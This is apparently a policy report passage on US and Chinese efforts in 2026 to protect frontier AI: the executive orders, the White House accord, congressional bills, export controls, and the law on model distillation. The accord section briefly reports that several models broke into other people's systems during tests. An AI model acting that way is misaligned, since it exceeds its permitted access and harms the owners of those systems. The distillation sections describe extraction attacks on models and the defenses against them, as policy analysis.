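### What the strikes mean for building AI abroad

American companies plan to put far more computing in the Gulf than Amazon had there. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus that could eventually reach five gigawatts. Such sites give American companies access to power and nearby customers, and could also keep some services running if something failed in the United States. But the war showed that Iran is able and willing to hit data centers in the area.

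The amount of spare capacity a company needs to withstand the loss of a site depends on how concentrated its computing is. If it divides its work equally between two sites and wants either to be able to carry everything, it must leave half its total capacity unused. With five equal sites, it can cover the loss of any one by keeping a fifth in reserve. A single giant campus is therefore expensive to back up, especially when good chips are scarce.

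A company could avoid some of that expense by using its reserve for work that can wait, such as training. If customers lose service, the company can pause the training run and lend them the chips. This works only if the chips are in a suitable place and the law allows customers' data to go there. A bank whose regulator requires it to keep data inside the country may not be able to use a spare data center abroad.

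Storing a closed model's weights in several countries makes the service harder to take offline but gives thieves more places to steal them from. It would be sensible to treat Gulf sites as extra capacity, and to avoid making any of them the only place that can run an essential service or that holds a company's most secret models.

### China's inland data centers

China has spread computing across its territory, though mainly for economic reasons. In February 2022 its government approved the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, a plan for eight national computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Several hubs are in inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper than in crowded coastal cities. The government wanted these regions to take over work that does not need an instant response, such as storage and backup.

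The project also gives China some protection in a war, since inland sites could keep running after an attack or blackout on the coast. Distance is not a serious problem for many AI services. The round trip through fiber cable to a data center 2,000 kilometers away takes only about 20 milliseconds, a delay that a person using a chatbot would not notice.

China's spare computing capacity may be hard to use. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the country's new data centers were running at an estimated 20 to 30% of capacity, and that the government wanted to link them into a network that could sell the surplus. Some centers use Nvidia chips and others use Huawei's, and software written for one generally needs changes before it runs well on the other, so developers can't freely move their work to whichever center has room. Moonshot's reported dependence on overseas computing also suggests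 that idle chips in western China are a poor substitute for the ones its engineers want.

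## What has the US executive branch ordered?

The Trump administration has ordered its own agencies to do a lot about AI security but has required very little of AI companies. None of the general measures it has announced since July 2025 requires private developers to protect their model weights to a particular standard. When officials wanted to hold back specific models in June 2026, they used export controls and direct requests instead. Much of what the agencies have produced is secret, so outsiders can judge only part of it.

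### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies and places no duties on companies. Its security measures have no deadlines.

The plan calls for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST to write technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These standards are for military and intelligence work, so a company training its next commercial model would not have to meet them. The plan also calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing center for AI, like those banks and power companies have had for decades, where a member that spots an attack can warn the others. Finally, the plan promotes "secure by design" AI, which means building in protections from the start. The specific tasks here are also assigned to the government, such as writing a standard for judging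 the AI that intelligence agencies use.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government how they protected their model weights. It required only reporting, but the reports could have shown officials which company's protection was weakest. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the Action Plan did not restore the requirement. Some AI safety advocates still gave the plan qualified support, according to Just Security, which expected the plan's effect to depend on how agencies carried it out.

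### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could hack. Most of the order's tasks concern attacks that use AI.

Several of the order's directives were due within 30 days. The Pentagon had to prioritize defending its own networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and any companies that chose to join. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

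The part about frontier models was due within 60 days. It requires the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

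All of this is voluntary for the developer. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered a single day would still be taking part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Since 2024, CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. In May 2026 it renegotiated them and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order gave the central decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and left NIST, which houses CAISI, with a consulting role.

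The order does much less about theft. Its opening section includes a promise to protect American inventions from adversaries, but none of its tasks requires anyone to secure a developer's model weights. A company could take part in every program the order creates and still keep a copy of its best model on an engineer's laptop.

### Why 90 days became 30

A draft that circulated in May would have given the government 90 days to review each model, but Trump declined to sign it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, attributed this to concern that such a long review would make American companies less competitive with China. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of conflict inside the White House before Trump signed the shorter version without ceremony.

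The Next Web calls the 90-day testing mandatory, but the leaked draft appears to have described its review as voluntary too. If so, the main change was the length of the review.

The worry about China is that waiting to release a model would use up the American lead. If Chinese models trail by four to seven months, a 90-day wait before an American company could sell its new model widely would use up 43% to 75% of that time, and a 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25%. But the wait delays only the release. The company can still use the model for its own research, and Chinese developers cannot train on the model's answers until they have access to it. The company would therefore mostly lose sales, including to customers who might choose a Chinese model in the meantime.

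Some opponents of regulation disliked even the 30-day version. An agency that tests every strong model before release already has most of what it would need to run a licensing system.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework for early access by the August 1 deadline, but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

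Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about White House meetings on August 4. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

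Those storage rules matter because giving the government access to a model can create another place to steal it from. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A review meant to improve security could weaken it if the government's copy were less secure than the company's.

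The framework excludes open-weight models. This makes little difference for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, but it is harder to justify for American developers. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

By mid-October the White House had still not published the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it released and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Large companies that know the rules can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models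 with foreign governments. The answer would matter particularly to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has produced some of the best public measurements of AI models' hacking ability.

### Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). That was 12 days after the deadline, though some of the work may have started earlier. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports of flaws and ranking them.

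Gold Eagle is meant to stop organizations from duplicating work, since two companies that scan the same free software will often find the same flaws. Participants report flaws, and Gold Eagle checks that they are real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which are most urgent and works on repairs, according to a senior official in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. This could ease Lohn's worry that a flood of patches would help attackers, but only if Gold Eagle released patches no faster than customers could install them.

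The White House has not named the companies taking part, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the country's infrastructure Gold Eagle reaches. Its budget is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it, and the White House says Gold Eagle uses existing resources. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for theft.

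### NSPM-11 and protection from theft

NSPM-11, the memorandum that Trump signed three days after the executive order, addresses the theft of models more directly than the order does. Besides setting rules for suppliers, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation.

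The White House says that agencies in these partnerships could share intelligence about attackers, help vet a company's staff, run joint exercises in which friendly teams attack the company's systems, and improve the security of data centers. They could also support research that companies cannot do alone. A company would struggle to buy most of this help. A developer can hire guards and security engineers, but it has no lawful way to check whether a job applicant appears in an intelligence agency's files.

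The memorandum also called for a plan by September 3 to give military and intelligence agencies enough computing power, including new AI sites built to high security requirements. Congress would have to provide the money. By October 3 the agencies had to draft baseline security practices for their own AI systems and submit them for White House review before publication. These practices bind only the agencies, but they might eventually influence private developers, since companies that want to sell to the Pentagon have a reason to meet its security standards.

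NSPM-11 does not require the agencies to publish the computing plan or announce the partnerships, and an annex due on September 3 is classified. Much could therefore happen without the public knowing. One related document, the September 8 advisory on Chinese distillation, is public.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

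- controls on what models can do, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The controls mainly concern how a model behaves. Companies should watch for abilities that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and make sure their models do not break into other people's systems, as several had done during tests that summer. An auditor might well check how a company guards its weights, but the accord's main terms do not specifically address theft.

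The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility.

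The accord's name reflects a change in official language. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but in federal documents since September 2026 it can refer to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. A search of federal documents for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" may miss the newest ones.

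On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. By mid-October the force had begun a 120-day period of work and told developers to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

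*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a date the accord had left open. The legal penalty for missing the deadline is unclear. However, the trade commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, so a company that advertised audits it never carried out might face action even though the accord is voluntary.

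### What the agencies delivered

| Measure | Duty | Deadline | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Defense and intelligence agencies, with NIST: standards for high-security data centers. Homeland Security: an AI information-sharing center | None | NSPM-11 called for high-security sites again in June 2026 |
| EO 14409: network defense | CISA: directives for civilian agencies, and help for states and small operators | July 2, 2026 | CISA and allied agencies issued related guidance on July 15 |
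| EO 14409: clearinghouse | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA: coordinate the search for flaws and their repair | July 2 | Launched July 14 as Gold Eagle; the companies are unnamed |
| EO 14409: hacking tests | NSA and other agencies: test models and set a threshold | August 1 | Classified |
| EO 14409: early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA: a voluntary framework | August 1 | Finished on time, according to the White House; unpublished as of October 13 |
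| NSPM-11: computing | White House science and budget offices: a plan that includes high-security sites | September 3 | Publication not required |
| NSPM-11: partnerships | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director and NSA: help willing companies protect their AI | October 3 | Announcement not required |
| NSPM-11: baseline practices | Intelligence director, Pentagon and NSA: security practices for their own systems | October 3 | White House review comes before publication |
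| September accord | Six companies: controls, audits and board oversight | None at first; December 31 for hiring auditors | Deadline still to come |

The July 15 guidance, which Inside Privacy mentions, came from CISA, the NSA and their British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts. It advised organizations on good practice in handling software flaws but was not an order.

In late November the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a coordinated campaign that includes modernizing federal systems. Because the administration is describing its own performance, the document is weak evidence that hospitals or power companies have become harder to attack. Better evidence would include how many serious flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix and how long customers took to install the patches.

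### Approval without a licensing law

EO 14409 bars licensing, but within ten days of the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led Anthropic to switch them off for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode "chaotic". The government later lifted the restrictions.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. The administration cleared a wider launch in July.

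The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The center, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, also warns that a president could use secret rules to favor friendly companies, though it concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. Hashim and colleagues, who write for an AI newsletter, likewise say the administration's current approach amounts to requiring approval before release.

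The center slightly overstates the conflict when it calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. Section 3(c) states only that the section itself does not authorize licensing. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as the export control law it used against Anthropic. The controls do contradict the order's promise to avoid burdensome regulation, because they left companies with the uncertainty of an approval system without published criteria or a clear way to appeal.

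Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. The same objection had helped defeat the 90-day draft a month earlier. A short delay for one model would probably do little harm, but a foreign customer who has lost access without warning may want a supplier whose service Washington cannot cut off.

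These interventions addressed who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. As far as the public record shows, the government did not require either company to protect its model weights from theft.

### Who is left to do the work

CISA has a role in most of the cybersecurity tasks in EO 14409, but it began 2025 with about 3,300 employees and had lost roughly 1,000 of them by that summer, after the administration offered buyouts and made cuts. In September 2025 it stopped funding a long-running center that gave state and local governments free or low-cost warnings about cyberattacks. It started 2026 without a Senate-confirmed director.

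These losses are directly relevant to the June order, which tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A large bank can hire its own specialists and join Gold Eagle as a partner, but a small water utility may have no full-time security staff and no one to install an urgent patch.

CISA was among the agencies behind Gold Eagle in July, but it was "nowhere to be seen" in the October announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The Force's leaders come from intelligence and consumer protection, while CISA has spent years working with infrastructure operators. Those operators may also be more reluctant to disclose their weaknesses to an intelligence chief or a regulator than to an agency whose main job is to help them.

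EO 14409 expands a program that places cybersecurity specialists in federal jobs, and NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can bring in when needed. Both could help the agencies get skilled people quickly, but they are less likely to replace the working relationships that CISA's former staff had built with local operators.

### The least careful company

Critics object most strongly to letting companies choose whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service points out that the June order will have gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

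The least careful company matters most for theft, because a thief can choose the target. Suppose five companies have models of similar strength and a spy service needs only one. Four of the companies each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the fifth, which has turned down all help, has a 50% chance. If the risks are independent, the spies have about a 59% chance of getting at least one model that year. Cutting the risk at the four careful companies to 1% each lowers this only to 52%, while cutting the fifth company's risk to 5% lowers it to 23%.

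A voluntary program is likely to attract the four careful companies. The accord is similarly limited because Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers hold copies of other developers' models, have not signed it.

The administration replies that speed and cooperation protect the country better than rules. Its best example is Gold Eagle, which was running six weeks after Trump signed the order. A federal regulation often takes a year or more, and attacks might have changed by the time it took effect. The companies also know their systems better than any regulator, and they may be more open with officials who cannot fine them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross credits "pro-growth policies" with letting the private sector lead in AI and cybersecurity.

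This is a good argument for sharing information about software flaws, because every participant gains from learning about a flaw in software it uses. It is a much weaker argument for protecting weights, because a company bears the whole cost of better security but only part of the harm from a theft. A developer in a close race can want better security and still put it off until after the next release.

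## What would Congress and outside experts add?

Outside experts mostly want to require large AI developers to do what the executive branch has only asked of them, such as meeting security standards and reporting break-ins. Congress has been more willing to restrict what China can buy and to propose penalties for copying American models. As of December 9, 2026, three export bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, but no general federal law required private developers to protect their model weights.

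Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills and passed very few. In August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed one enacted law, a 2025 act against publishing sexual images without consent.

### Rules for the companies that hold the weights

Two states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report and takes effect in January 2027. Lohn finds both laws too vague about what companies must do.

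SB 53 also leaves a gap for espionage, because it counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and ran it quietly, the company might not have to report the theft.

Lohn proposes a more specific federal law. To address the usual objection that security rules crush small firms, it would cover only companies that can afford to comply, using thresholds like those in SB 53. One is based on spending on computing and the other on revenue of at least $500 million. The computing test would cover a startup that had raised billions and trained a frontier model but sold little. A revenue test alone would miss such a company, even though a spy might target it.

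If Congress will not pass a law, Lohn suggests copying the rules for pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered pipeline operators to report attacks, and later to take specific precautions. The Biden and Trump administrations both upheld such directives. CISA oversees the information technology sector much as the TSA oversees pipelines, so it might be able to order AI companies to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. But its legal authority to do so is doubtful. Congress gave the TSA explicit power to issue security directives and gave CISA no power as broad, so a company would have good grounds to sue over an order. CISA is also short of staff.

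Mandatory standards have some support among the administration's allies as well as its critics. Mahmood (2026) proposes minimum security standards for all American AI developers in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The Pentagon would impose the standards whether or not a company had a military contract. Mahmood makes the familiar argument that companies left to themselves spend too little on security. He would also forbid AI companies to fire employees who report security weaknesses through approved channels, and would have the NSA stage mock attacks on the developers.

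Verification is the hardest problem for all these plans because there is still no agreed way to audit an AI company's security. A law passed now could produce a lot of paperwork about precautions that would not stop a capable state, but it could still end the worst lapses, such as keeping model weights on researchers' laptops.

Two Senate efforts would create narrower or different duties. S. 4656, a pending bill, covers companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon, and its definition of an incident includes the theft of model weights. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft. In September, its negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove the reporting rules in California and New York unless it included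 its own.

Lohn suggests a different kind of leverage, which is that AI companies want public help with energy, water, financing and permits for their data centers. Congress could require them to prove they can protect their technology before they receive that help. A company that needed no help could ignore the condition, but few companies building gigawatt sites can do without public help.

### A standard for data centers

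The proposals from the think tank IAPS concern the buildings and the equipment in them. They are recommendations to governments, not bills.

The first is a security standard specifically for AI data centers. NIST would lead the work with CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon and industry. The standard would begin with today's best practices and add protection against the most capable states in later phases. This phased approach partly answers the objection that nobody yet knows how to provide that protection. Governments could require compliance from their suppliers or from companies exporting chips. Companies could also use the standard to show insurers and investors that their security was good.

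Some protections have to be part of a data center's design, and companies are building data centers now. A standard that took three years to write would come too late for much of the construction it was meant to improve. Some work has begun. The AI Action Plan called for a standard for military and intelligence data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson drafted their analysis for NIST.

The second proposal is to fund neglected research, such as protecting AI chips against side-channel attacks and preventing the unauthorized removal of model weights. IAPS would have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire two program managers for hardware and supply chain security. It also suggests prizes and small business grants. The third proposal is to find out which data center parts come from China and move production of the important ones elsewhere.

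IAPS also wants companies and governments to share information about attacks, including near misses. When an intruder got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, the company decided that the person was acting alone and did not notify the authorities. It may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to check. The government could require reports by covering AI data centers under a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, whose detailed rule was still unfinished when IAPS wrote. Companies may fear that a report will leak or be used against them, but IAPS argues that governments could share declassified intelligence about the attackers in return.

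### What the defense acts require

Members of Congress attach other measures to the annual defense authorization act because it is almost certain to pass. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains most of the federal law on AI security, but it mainly governs the Pentagon and its suppliers.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems. According to Legis1, the policy must address risks including poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reports that the act also orders a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI technology. Mahmood calls the framework a valuable first step, but objects that it covers only direct military contractors and that the act sets no timeline for implementing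 it. Intelligence agencies have separate duties to test the AI they use, according to Lawfare.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, as introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "security playbook" on how to protect advanced AI from theft. Developers would not have to follow it.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was still a bill on December 9. The House had passed an earlier version in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee would consider the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had released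 separate versions.

The AI security measures proposed for the annual defense bill vary considerably in ambition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that called for strategies to protect advanced models' weights and a study of whether the Pentagon should lead a centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence or similarly advanced AI.

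### Does distillation break American law?

Distillation is legal in itself, and it is uncertain whether the campaigns against American companies broke criminal law, because distillers mostly collect the answers that the companies sell. Lohn lists three kinds of law that might apply.

The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. So a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has broken a contract, but perhaps not this law. Using a false identity or opening a new account after a ban looks more like unauthorized access. For this reason, Just Security argues that this law may fit the Chinese campaigns better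 than trade secret law does.

Copyright may not cover a model's answers, because American law protects only works with human authors. The weights might qualify for protection, but the distiller never copies them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but that is little help if the material behind the lock has no copyright.

Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret. A developer keeps its model's weights secret but sells the model's answers to millions of people. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product works by studying it, but not obtaining secrets through misrepresentation. Prosecutors would have to argue that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does. They would also struggle to prove that particular answers produced particular abilities in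 the Chinese model, as 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), from a Chinese business site, points out.

Even a strong case might achieve little, because the defendants are in China and unlikely to stand trial. Most proposals therefore rely on sanctions and export controls, which the government can impose without a conviction.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on distillation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" and sets penalties for foreigners who carry one out, but it creates no new crime and leaves the questions about existing law open.

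The definition covers extracting a closed American model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

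The State Department would have 180 days to assess which foreign entities carry out such attacks or supply the accounts for them. It would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. A committee of agencies would also decide whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. In the original text, this listing provision applies only to attacks after the assessment is finished, so Anthropic's evidence about 16 million earlier exchanges would not trigger it.

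The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The vote came on April 22. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the defense bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The full House had not passed the bill by July, although 虎嗅网 reported that month that it had. On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Press accounts of the December defense text name three export bills but not this one.

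FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the bill would close a loophole in chip controls, because a developer that copies an American model needs fewer chips of its own. The cost looks modest, at an estimated $35 million through 2031 according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which also expected the bill to affect very few people.

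Critics worry that the bill could affect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), from a Taiwanese news service, reports objections that the bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. The bill's original text counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", so a university team in Toronto that trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could qualify. The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits, but this lets the owner decide which research is legitimate. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against anyone on the list, since officials might otherwise rely on the word of companies that compete with the accused.

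Their narrower definition seems clearly better because it would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which used fraudulent accounts on a huge scale, but would not cover the Toronto team.

It is less certain that the penalties would deter anyone. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but in the summer of 2026 it released two of the world's strongest open-weight models. Just Security proposes escalating from the Entity List to sanctions on individual executives and account resellers, and finally to a freeze on the companies' assets. It concedes that China might retaliate by restricting minerals, and suggests telling the companies in advance what they would have to do to end the pressure.

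A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance to help American companies prevent them. Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides announced it in October, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Harrigan fears that China can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much, then pull ahead if the American market falters.

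Companies have a commercial reason to follow voluntary guidance. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October its new defenses had cut the amount of reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Anthropic put its detector's false alarm rate below 0.1%. It also warned that distillers would move to less protected companies, which is a good argument for a common standard. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, suggested instead that such defenses reduce the need for the government to step in.

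### Chips, tools and cloud access

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, recommended the Chip Security Act, which concerns smuggling, and five other bills to restrict China's access to American technology.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the use of advanced chips over the internet as it controls exports | Passed the House in January 2026 |
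| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require a license to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern | In the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Seek matching controls on chipmaking machines from allies, then close remaining gaps without them. It would also restrict servicing of machines already in advanced Chinese factories | In the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| SCALE Act | Set limits on chip exports according to what China can make for itself, so that American chips do not fill the gap | Recommended in April 2026 |
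| STOP Shells Act | Extend export restrictions to subsidiaries that blacklisted companies own by majority | Pending in the House |

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support.

The STOP Shells Act would make the Entity List harder to evade. Just Security cites research showing that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule against this in 2025 but suspended it as part of the trade truce, and a law would be harder to give up in trade negotiations.

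### Chinese models in American systems

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense act already bans the Pentagon from using covered AI, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must remove any covered AI it has.

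Two proposals would go further. The Senate's earlier version of the fiscal 2027 bill named ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, and covered models substantially derived from theirs. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would apply to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models. It would make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

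Covering derived models stops a supplier from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the government, but it could be expensive for small software companies. A company with ten employees may not know which model is inside a tool it bought. The Senate text also counts distilled models as derived. If China's Commerce Ministry is right that many American companies distill Chinese models, the ban could cover some American products.

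In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published a joint report that covers more than government purchasing. Its recommendations come under five headings and are not a bill.

The first proposal is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Unlike a ban, this would address the reason companies gave for using the Chinese models. Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that the American startup Reflection AI released in October, is a start, though Moonshot's newest model is about six times as large. Chinese agencies and criminals could also download a strong American model, but that matters less if it is no better at hacking than the Chinese models they can already get.

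The second heading, "Know What Is Running", covers disclosing which models are in use. A disclosure rule would cost much less than replacing the models, and a power company could learn that it depended on one of them before something went wrong. But each company would have to rely on what its suppliers said, and anyone can rename an open-weight model. The rule would work best if it started with the companies that build models into products, since they know which models they downloaded.

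The third and longest set of recommendations covers sharing information on threats and strengthening defenses. In April the select committee had already asked Congress to authorize and fund the AI information-sharing center that the AI Action Plan proposed. The committees devote only about a page to the fourth set, on penalizing illicit extraction. In the last set, they call for durable rules and work with allies, since without allies' help a Chinese developer barred from American services could look for access through another country.

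## How does China protect its own AI?

China protects its AI mainly through state orders. It keeps foreign chips out of some data centers, makes leading AI specialists get permission to travel abroad, and requires companies to register before sending certain technology overseas. In the summer of 2026, officials discussed cutting off foreign access to the best Chinese models and treating AI theft as a national security offense. By early December, China had not publicly adopted either idea in that form. Little is known about how well Chinese developers guard their model weights.

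### What China is afraid of

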